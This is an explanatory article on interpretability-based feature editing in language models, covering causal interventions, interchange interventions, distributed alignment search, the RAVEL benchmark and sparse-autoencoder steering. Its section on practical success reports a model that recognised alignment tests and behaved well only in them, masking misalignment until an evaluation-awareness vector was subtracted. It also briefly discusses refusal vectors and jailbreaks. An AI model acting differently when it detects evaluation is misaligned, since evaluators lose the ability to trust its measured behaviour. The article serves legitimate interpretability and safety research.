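# Feature editing in language models: choosing an edit by causal intervention and showing that it changes only what was intended

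## What a feature edit is and what makes one principled

Feature editing changes how a language model behaves by altering the internal pattern that represents one concept, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the country a city is in. It leaves the prompt unchanged and has a narrower target than ordinary retraining. People edit features to remove a bias, correct a fact, change a trait such as how readily the model refuses requests, or test a theory of how the model works. The practice comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by analyzing their internal computations.

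A model's output is easy to change, since almost any large disturbance to its internals will do so. It is much harder to show that an edit changed the output for the intended reason and changed little else. Much of the vocabulary for showing this comes from causal inference, the theory of how to draw conclusions about causes from data.

### Activations, features and edits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and carries the vectors through a stack of layers, at the end of which it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, compare the running vector for each token, the residual stream, to a highway through the model. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, the feed-forward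 block processes each token on its own, and both add their results to the stream. If $x^l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier blocks added, so an edit at one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, usually written $h$.

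A single number in an activation rarely represents a single concept. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks hold more features than they have neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for a direction $v$ whose product with the activation, $v^\top h$, rises and falls with the concept. Some concepts seem to need more than one direction, so Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the activation or of a re-expression of it, and use experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything. The best-known re-expression comes from the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

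An edit can happen at run time or in the weights. A run-time edit alters an activation while the model processes an input and leaves the stored model alone. In its simplest form, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, the editor adds a fixed steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

Other run-time edits replace part of the activation, for instance with its value on a different input. A weight edit changes the stored parameters, so it applies to every later input without further intervention. ROME and MEMIT, two methods for rewriting facts, work this way, as does fine-tuning. An operator can switch off a run-time edit or apply it to only some conversations, whereas a weight edit is present in every copy of the edited model.

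### Three kinds of causal question

Both sorts of edit are interventions, in which the experimenter sets some internal value and lets the rest of the computation run. Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(h := \tilde h)$ to distinguish this from observation. The expression $p(y \mid h = \tilde h)$ describes the outputs $y$ on runs where the activation happened to equal $\tilde h$, while $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ describes the outputs when the experimenter forces that value on every run, whatever the prompt. The two can differ because prompts that naturally lead to $\tilde h$ may have other things in common that also affect the output. Joshi and colleagues use the same notation for weight edits, $do(\theta := \theta')$, and extend it to changes such as steering, where the new value depends on the old one.

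Pearl also sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Under his rule, evidence from one level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their worked example.

At the level of association, a researcher gathers prompts, labels each by whether the model refused or complied, and checks whether the activations predict the label ($p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. Editing a decodable feature also may not change the model's behavior as intended. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2026), earlier work on CLIP, a model that links images with text, found that only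 about 10 to 15% of its sparse-autoencoder features were meaningfully steerable.

An interventional test checks whether the researcher can cause refusal. The researcher replaces the activation $h$ with $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$. A difference shows that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may produce refusals equally well and the model may not need this one. It also does not show what would happen with a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

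Counterfactual questions are about one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak has drawn a harmful answer on prompt $x_0$, we can ask which change to the activation would have made the model refuse on that run. Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer from the observed run the unrecorded factors that shaped it, set the activation to its new value, and recompute the output with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written on that run if its layer-5 activation had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". Even a sound answer applies only to that forward pass. Extending it to other inputs requires a structural model, which describes how the internal variables depend on one another.

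In their view, ordinary activation patching (running the model with one activation replaced) carries out only the middle step. There is some reason to doubt this, because a network with fixed weights is deterministic except for the sampling of tokens. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation swapped therefore looks very much like carrying out all the steps, and they themselves list as an open question when the two coincide in transformers. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that the distinction between levels can even disappear in form for language models. When one conditions only on the root variable of the causal model, the one that nothing else in it causes, counterfactual and observational distributions take the same form, although they still mean different things. An activation in the middle of the network is not a root variable, so that result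 does not by itself carry over to feature edits.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as a stronger claim than the method supported, typically because a patching result was described as "the circuit" for a behaviour. This figure is uncertain because language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately with one another, and it drops to 47% if conventional phrases are excused. It also does not show that the underlying findings are wrong, since many people write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from". Readers of feature-editing papers therefore cannot tell from the verb alone what an experiment established.

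### Trial and error, and the alternative

Much editing in practice is done by trial and error. Someone collects a few prompts that show a behaviour and a few that do not, averages the difference between their activations, and adds the result at various layers and strengths until the output looks right. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points to a well-documented weakness of using a fixed strength, which can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. A more serious problem is how the edit is selected. With thousands of dimensions, dozens of layers and a free choice of strength, some setting will probably produce the wanted text. The search stops at that setting, and no earlier result would have counted as evidence against the edit.

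Joshi and colleagues want researchers to commit themselves further. The first commitment is to an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a refusal edit it might be the average change in the probability $r$ of refusing, over a stated population $p$ of prompts:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\, r\big(x;\, do(h := h + \alpha v)\big) - r(x) \,\right].$$

Writing the claim down forces the researcher to make choices that trial and error leaves open, such as which prompts count and what the comparison is. The researcher also names the class of interventions the claim covers, because an edit may succeed under one class and fail under another. Adding $v$ at one layer within a given range of strengths is one class, and deleting the component along $v$ is another.

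The remaining commitment is to state which rival explanations fit the evidence equally well, a set that statisticians call an equivalence class. Suppose that adding $v$ raises the refusal rate on harmful requests. The vector might represent refusal, or it might represent harmfulness, so that the model now treats every request as more dangerous than it is. It might also disrupt the computation so badly that a stock apology becomes the most likely output. All three explanations are consistent with the higher refusal rate. Asking the edited model to rate how harmful the requests are would help to separate the first two, because only a harmfulness vector should raise the ratings. A quantity is identifiable when the available tests are enough to determine its value, and how much must be determined depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the right subspace may be enough for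 steering, while editing a fact requires picking out the individual elements within that subspace.

### Is the theory necessary?

Many practitioners would say that an edit that works needs none of this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) supports this view with an example from Anthropic. Anthropic's alignment tests had measured a 0% misalignment rate for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this turned out to reflect the model's ability to recognise tests and behave well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment. The post concludes that "partial understanding sufficed" and recommends choosing a proxy task (an objective test that tracks the real goal), trying the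 simplest methods first, and judging them by their results.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail on the real goal. This is equivalent to the identifiability requirement. They point to edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt and to steering vectors whose strength is wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They accept that such methods may be adequate for exploration, but argue that safety-critical use requires asking why a method works and when it will stop working.

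The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. Google DeepMind's team warns that optimising hard for a proxy can overfit to its quirks. It also says that a core difficulty of the Sonnet work is telling suppressed test awareness from side effects of the intervention, which is a question about rival explanations. The 8% might be behaviour that test awareness had hidden, or the vector itself might have made the model behave worse, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Still, the pragmatists have a point that the theory has not yet answered. Joshi and colleagues concede that nobody has yet validated their framework prospectively, by using it to predict which edits will fail before they do. For now the framework is mostly useful for making people state what they are claiming, so someone who makes only modest claims about an edit needs little of it.

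### Four claims an edit can make

Researchers may make up to four separate claims about a successful edit, and each needs its own evidence. Which claims matter depends on the purpose of the edit. How the edit works inside the model may not matter to someone who wants less biased translations, but it is the main concern for someone testing a theory of the model.

The most basic claim is that the edit has its intended effect. Researchers call the extent of this effect efficacy. This is an interventional claim about an estimand such as $\tau$, and testing it requires comparing the edited model with the unedited model and with models given other edits of similar size.

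Selectivity is the extent to which the edit leaves other behaviour unchanged. For example, a refusal vector might also make the model refuse requests for recipes, and testing only harmful requests would not reveal this side effect. Nobody can test all behaviour, so the strength of a selectivity claim depends on which behaviours the editor checked.

An editor may also claim that the edit acts through the model's own computation. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a control handle, which changes the output, from a causal variable, which the model itself uses to produce the output. Supporting the claim requires tests of the mechanism. Some of these come from causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* why output alone is poor evidence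 for the claim. They steered one model towards putting verbs into the past tense and another towards translating English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on prompts that properly demonstrated the task and on scrambled versions of those prompts. When scaled down to that length, the vectors did almost nothing. So, at least at the layer tested, the steering worked without recreating the activation that the model reaches when it performs the task unaided. The study covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering was effective there, so it shows that the claim can fail but not how often.

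The last claim is that the edit holds on new inputs. In causal inference, the study of when an effect measured in one setting carries over to another is called transportability. Testing on more prompts of the same kind helps only a little, because different vectors can have the same effect on every test prompt and different effects on other prompts. For example, testing a refusal vector only on blunt requests for dangerous instructions doesn't show whether it works when the same request is presented as fiction.

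## Stating what should change and what should stay the same

Testing an edit's efficacy and selectivity requires a written statement of what the edit should do. Suppose someone wants a language model to place Paris in Japan but otherwise describe the city as before. This leaves questions open, such as whether the model should also place Paris in Asia. The editor can settle them by writing a small causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one.

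This wish needs five variables. The name of the city sets its country, language and continent, and the wording of the prompt sets the queried attribute. The output copies whichever of the three attributes the prompt asks about. The edit sets the country to Japan and touches nothing else, so every prompt now has a required answer:

| Prompt | Answer for Paris | Answer for Tokyo | Required answer after the edit |
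|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Paris in? | France | Japan | Japan |
| Which language do people in Paris speak? | French | Japanese | French |
| Which continent is Paris in? | Europe | Asia | Europe |

The last row puts Paris in both Japan and Europe because this causal model doesn't connect the country to the continent. That model suits someone testing whether the network stores the attributes separately. Someone correcting a fact would want a coherent alternative world, so they would make the continent depend on the country, and the required answer would become Asia.

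### Comparing the causal model with the network

The edit can work as specified only if something inside the network plays the part of the country variable. Causal abstraction makes that condition exact. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the causal model and $\mathcal{L}$ for the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, begin with an alignment. It assigns each variable of $\mathcal{H}$ its own part of the network, together with a rule that translates the values of that part into values of the variable. Let $\tau$ translate whole network states in this way and let $\omega$ translate interventions. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in $\mathcal{H}$,

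$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},$$

where each side stands for the state the system reaches after the intervention. Intervening in the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the causal model. Since a feature usually spreads over many neurons, the theory allows a change of coordinates, such as a rotation, before the alignment.

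Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which replace part of the activation on one input (the base) with its value on another (the source). The Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum $S$, then adds the third.

On the base input [1, 3, 5], the causal model computes $S = 4$ and outputs 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], it computes $S = 9$ and outputs 15. Putting the source's $S$ into the base computation gives 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, runs it on the source input while recording the activation thought to hold $S$, and reruns it on the base input with the recorded activation in place. An output of 14 is fairly strong evidence for the hypothesis, because an activation that played no role would leave the answer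 at 9, and one that already held the full total would give 15.

If the feature is a subspace of the activation, the experimenter swaps only that part. With $P$ as the projection onto the subspace, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ as the base and source activations, the new activation is

$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = P h_s + (I - P) h_b.$$

The swapped part always has a value that the network produces on some real input, and we can tell from that source input what the value should represent. An arbitrary vector has neither advantage. But the combined activation may still be one that no input produces, because it joins part of one run to the rest of another.

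Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{L}_{b \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{b \leftarrow s}(b)\}\right].$$

IIA is averaged over a chosen distribution of base and source inputs, so choosing different inputs can change the score. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. A network can get every ordinary answer right and still have imperfect IIA, because it computes those answers differently from the hypothesis.

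IIA also takes nothing from the causal model except its final output. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, conclude that the investigator need not write a full algorithm. A list of possible answers and a rule for choosing among them is enough. Let $q(b)$ and $q(s)$ be the probabilities the unedited model gives to those answers on the base and on the source, and let $\gamma(b)$ be 1 if the base prompt asks about the edited attribute and 0 if it does not. The target is then

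$$\gamma(b)\,q(s) + (1 - \gamma(b))\,q(b).$$

After the Paris edit, a question about which country Paris is in should get the answer for Tokyo, and any other question about Paris should get the same answer as before. This rule specifies the network's outputs but not how it arrives at them.

### How the choice of pairs defines the task

A counterfactual pair is ideally two inputs that differ only in the concept to be edited. Such pairs are easy to write for the number of a noun ("the key" and "the keys"). But no real city is just like Paris except for its country, so the editor has to separate the attributes by choosing sources and questions carefully. Geneva, where people also speak French, is a poor source for testing whether the edit preserved the language, because the answer would be French even if the edit had copied Geneva's language along with its country.

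Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". In their example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

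A good pair of multiple-choice questions separates two variables. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the swapped feature holds the answer's position, the network should output the base's fourth label, A. If the feature holds the answer's letter, the network should output D. If both questions used the same labels in the same order, the two hypotheses would predict the same letter, and the swap could not distinguish them.

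Arithmetic tests can have a similar problem. Mueller and colleagues test for a "carry the one" variable by running 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47. Because 30 + 47 has no carry, the predicted answer falls from 42 to 32. If the second sum did have a carry, the predicted answer would stay at 42, and a swap that did nothing would pass the test.

Muratore and Mathis measured how much it matters which source is matched with which base when training a subspace for answer position at one layer of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered accuracy by at most 1.34 points, while drawing the sources from a less varied pool lowered it by 5.63. Variety therefore seems to matter more than careful matching for finding a feature, although this is one task at one site. Careful matching matters more in a test set, because pairs on which the rival hypotheses agree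 can't distinguish between them, however many such pairs there are.

### RAVEL: a test with both demands

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of whether an edit can change one attribute and keep the others. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has at least 500 members and four to six attributes. The attributes of a city are its country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. Some prompts ask for an attribute, and others only mention the entity ("Tokyo is a large city") and serve as sources. One split holds back entities for testing and another holds back prompt templates, so a method cannot succeed by memorising its training cases. The researchers kept only entities and prompts on which the model under study, Llama2-7B, was nearly always right.

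The Cause score is the share of swaps after which the model answers a prompt about the target attribute with the source's value. The Iso score, for isolation, is the share of swaps after which the model still answers a prompt about another attribute with the base's value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall Disentangle score is the average of the two.

Suppose an editor uses Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, swaps in Tokyo's country feature, and runs 100 prompts about the country of Paris and 100 about its other attributes. In this invented example, 90 of the first group now give Japan and 60 of the second still give the right answer for Paris. Replacing the whole Paris activation with Tokyo's might raise the first number to 95 but lower the second to 5. An editor who ranked edits by the first number alone would choose the full replacement, even though it changes far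 more of the answers that should stay the same.

The average of 75 is not much better as a summary. If the editor pairs each country prompt with one of the other prompts, both answers are right in 50 to 60 of the pairs, depending on how far the failures overlap. The average also doesn't show which kinds of prompt failed. If 25 prompts in the second group asked about language and the model answered "Japanese" to all of them, the Iso score could still be 60%, even though the edit had changed the language every time.

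Huang and colleagues' results include a case like this. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from interchange interventions, had a Cause score of 83.8% for the country of unseen cities but an Iso score of only 30.1%. A multi-task version, which also trains on keeping the other attributes, had a Cause score of 65.6% and an Iso score of 82.7%. The multi-task version was plainly the better edit for this purpose, but the Cause score alone would have ranked it second.

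The table gives the overall Disentangle scores, in percent. All the methods acted on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components (directions of greatest variance) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
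| Learned mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Learned mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The table lacks a baseline for an edit that does nothing, which would average about 50 because it would preserve almost everything and change almost nothing. The learned mask came close to this for the size of physical objects, where it preserved 98% of the other attributes and changed 2% of the targets. On this average, then, the sparse autoencoder did no better than leaving the model alone. The multi-task methods had an advantage because their training objective includes what the Iso score measures.

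All five supervised methods had difficulty separating the same pairs of attributes. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. The agreement between methods suggests that the model itself links these attributes, though the methods may share a weakness. An editor can therefore specify a change clearly and still find that no available edit achieves it.

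Later work has applied the same test to new models and methods. *SAEBench* (2025) made RAVEL one of its standard evaluations for sparse autoencoders, using a learned mask to choose which dictionary entries to transfer. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of 0.6 for a new autoencoder, roughly double that of others with similarly few active entries. In the newest comparison (November 2026), Muratore and Mathis found that their method trailed DAS, which trains on known counterfactual answers, on every model and attribute they measured, but beat the other published methods in all but one case. They attribute the gap to their training targets, which come from the model's own answer probabilities. On RAVEL, those probabilities are spread thinly over many answers.

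### When the causal model fits only some inputs

Many hypotheses get an intermediate IIA. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an IIA of 70% would mean that the causal model is mostly right or that it is a misleading account of a network that does something else. They suggest that the network may work differently on different inputs, so that one causal model fits some inputs and another fits the rest.

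They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on short Boolean expressions and assigned each input to whichever causal model described it best. At perfect IIA, a single causal model explained half the inputs or fewer, and one combination of two explained 75%. Inputs that fitted neither went to a trivial causal model, which specifies only that the input determines the output. This model is always faithful but explains nothing. They therefore report how many inputs a hypothesis covers alongside its accuracy, since a hypothesis can be made more accurate by covering fewer inputs.

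Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned this idea into a diagnostic method. They first restrict the inputs to those the network answers correctly, so that they don't mistake an ordinary error for a failed hypothesis. They then find a candidate feature, for example with DAS, and swap it between every pair of inputs in a sample. They link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions. A bucket is a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. Finally, they train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input, which tests whether the boundary is real and helps show what defines it.

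Li and colleagues' simplest case is a network trained to compute $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, where each $o$ is true half the time. One early site seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The buckets split cleanly by whether $o_1 \land o_2$ was true, which suggests that the site held only $o_3$. If so, a swap goes wrong only when the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ on $o_1 \land o_2$. With independent conditions, that happens with probability $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$, which gives an expected IIA of about 0.81, close to the observed value. So the score was middling because the site had been labelled as the final answer when it precisely encoded $o_3$. Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \land o_2$ to the causal model as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the rest of the computation.

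The method also works on a pretrained model. Gemma-2 2B received ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about who had filled a given container. The hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant sentence held for the first three sentences and the last, but mostly failed for the six in between. An editor could state that limit in the specification and apply a position edit only where the hypothesis holds.

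On RAVEL, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a language feature for cities in Llama-3.1-8B, but its IIA on held-out cases was only 14.3%. IIA was around 98% in two buckets, but one consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so an edit with no effect would pass. High accuracy in such a bucket therefore doesn't show that the feature can change a city's language. Scoring only the swaps whose predicted answer differs from the base's original answer would exclude these cases.

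## Finding the feature to edit

Once an editor has written down the answers an edit should produce, they need to find which part of the activation to change. Editors commonly use four methods to find candidates, which differ mainly in what the editor has to supply.

| Method | What the editor supplies | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Activations labelled by concept | One direction |
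| Linear probe | Activations labelled by concept | One direction or a small subspace |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A large body of unlabelled text, then a rule for choosing | Thousands of candidate directions |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Pairs of inputs, with the answer each swap should give | A subspace |

Only DAS runs the edited network during the search. The other methods identify patterns in recorded activations, so the editor has to test afterwards whether changing a pattern changes the network's answers.

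### Directions from labelled examples

A difference of means is the average activation on inputs that have the concept minus the average on inputs that lack it:

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

This takes no training, but $v$ includes every average difference between the groups. If the prompts a model refuses are also longer than the ones it answers, $v$ will partly represent length. Counterfactual pairs reduce this problem because the prompts in each pair differ in little besides the feature of interest.

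A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, $w^\top h + b$. The weights that detect a concept best can be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose a concept $c$ adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, and both coordinates also contain the same random noise $n$, so that $h = (c + n,\; n)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and recovers $c$ exactly, so the ideal probe has weights $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only the first coordinate, and the difference of means approaches $(1, 0)$ as the number of examples grows. Adding the probe's weights to the activation would also lower the second coordinate.

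For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues used a more thorough probe. It is trained to find the subspace whose removal from the activation most reduces a classifier's ability to predict the attribute from what is left. That subspace should contain any information about the attribute that a linear classifier could use, but editing it scored about the same as leaving the model unchanged.

### Distributed alignment search

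Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises the result of the swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a tiny network to show why a search over single neurons can fail. The network computes "$p$ and $q$" from two inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

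On the input (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying $p$ from the second input into the first should change the output to "true". Replacing only the first neuron's value gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If the experimenter undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the network correctly outputs "true". The network keeps $p$ separate from $q$ along a direction that combines both neurons.

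DAS learns such directions. Let the rows of a matrix $R$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The edited activation is

$$h_{\text{edited}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This is the interchange intervention on a subspace from before, with $P = R^\top R$. Take a base activation of (1, 2), a source activation of (3, 0), and a single direction, (0.6, 0.8):

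1. The source minus the base is (2, −2).
2. Multiplying by $R$ gives the difference along the direction: 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4.
3. Multiplying by $R^\top$ turns that back into a vector: −0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.24, −0.32).
4. Adding it to the base gives (0.76, 1.68).

The edit changes the activation's value along the chosen direction from the base's 2.2 to the source's 1.8. Along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), the edited activation keeps the base's value of −0.4.

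To train $R$, the editor draws a pair of inputs and works out from the causal model which answer $y^*$ the swap should give. The network then runs on the base with the edited activation in place, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make $y^*$ more likely:

$$\min_R \; \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)}\left[-\log p\big(y^* \mid b;\; do(h := h_{\text{edited}})\big)\right], \qquad RR^\top = I.$$

The network's weights stay frozen, so training cannot give it a new ability. However, training can still find a direction that works through a pathway the network does not normally use, and only a separate test of the mechanism can rule this out.

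In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. DAS found subspaces for the two equality judgements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, while a brute-force search over alignments to groups of neurons reached at most 60%. They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which contain no such judgements. It failed on small ones, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A high IIA is therefore somewhat weaker evidence when the search space is very large.

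The original method requires the editor to choose the number of rows in $R$. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced that choice with a learned boundary $b$. Their version, Boundless DAS, rotates the whole activation and swaps each rotated coordinate by a fraction between 0 and 1. For a single variable, the fraction for coordinate $i$ is roughly

$$m_i = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{b - i}{T}\right).$$

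Training gradually lowers the temperature $T$, until coordinates before the boundary swap completely and those after it do not swap at all.

### Penalising unwanted changes

The multi-task version of DAS that Huang and colleagues tested on RAVEL adds a penalty for changing other attributes. If $A$ is the target attribute and $O$ is the set of other attributes, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(A \to \text{source's value}) + \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{a \in O} \text{loss}(a \to \text{base's value}).$$

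For a country edit with Paris as base and Tokyo as source, training pushes the model towards "Japan" when the prompt asks for the country, and towards "French" and "Europe" when it asks for the language and continent. The resulting features could occupy only about 4% of the activation's dimensions. The penalty covers only the attributes the editor lists, so this version still doesn't protect any they forgot.

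Most users of DAS take the target answers from the correct solution to the task, which is a problem when the network gets the task wrong. Muratore and Mathis compared training targets on school science questions, using Gemma-2 2B. In swaps from questions the model had answered wrongly, the edited run gave the model's own wrong answer in 72.1% of cases when training had used correct answers, and in 85.9% when training had used the model's own probabilities. The model's own answers are the better target for an editor who wants to know what the model represents.

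### Graded variables

Interchange needs a source input with the desired value, which is awkward for a concept that varies by degrees. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, set the value directly. Their method is closer to a probe than to DAS, because it fits the direction to recorded activations and does no training on swaps. They compress the activation vectors to a few dozen principal components, rescale these to a common spread, and fit a regression that predicts the variable as $\beta_0 + \beta^\top z$. To change the prediction from $\hat\eta$ to a chosen value $\eta^*$, they make the smallest possible move:

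$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta^* - \hat\eta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta.$$

With $\beta = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\beta_0 = 0$ and $z = (1, 2)$, the prediction is 2.2. Changing the prediction to 1.8 moves $z$ to (0.76, 1.68). This is the same result as in the DAS example, but here the editor chose the value instead of taking it from a source.

The test case was verb bias, or how strongly a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". Language models tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just seen, and a steering vector made from example sentences reproduces this tendency. Zhou and colleagues edited the verb bias in these vectors for 22 verbs in Llama-2 13B. Unedited vectors pushed the model further towards the "to" form when they came from verbs that favour it. Reversing the bias values reversed this trend, and giving every verb the same extreme value flattened it, as expected if verb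 bias has a causal role.

The vectors also contained a signal of a second variable, how surprising the example sentence was, and editing it shifted the model's preferences in a graded way. When models read the examples themselves, surprising ones have a stronger effect, but the unedited vectors did not show this difference. So editing a variable can have orderly effects even when the variable has no visible effect in the unedited vector.

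### Choosing from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder needs no concept in advance. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of mostly zero coefficients $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations accurately with few active coefficients. Huang and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on activations with 4,096 dimensions. An editor changes a feature by changing its coefficient and decoding the result. The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, so the editor has to add back the part the autoencoder missed or accept changes unrelated to the edit.

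*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so the useful ones still have to be found. Researchers usually read the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and name the feature accordingly. Huang and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict the attribute from the coefficients, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and kept the features whose weights remained nonzero. Both methods select features by when they fire, which the encoder determines, but the effect of an edit depends on the decoder's vector and on what later layers do with it. A feature can track a concept perfectly even if later layers don't use that concept.

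Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the two roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector most directly promotes. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the top-ranked token from the list becomes.

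In Gemma-2 models, features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, those with high output scores were mostly in the last third, and few features scored high on both. One layer-8 feature, which fired on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

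They then discarded features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods that scores results from 0 to 2. In AxBench's own run at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, SAE features scored 0.191, below difference of means at 0.322. With the strictest filter, SAE features scored 0.546. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but SAE features scored 0.293 in their own run without any filter, so the filter accounts for less than a doubling. At layer 31, it raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers. The output score also favours features that make the model write particular words, which suits steering towards a topic but may not help an editor find the feature for a city's country.

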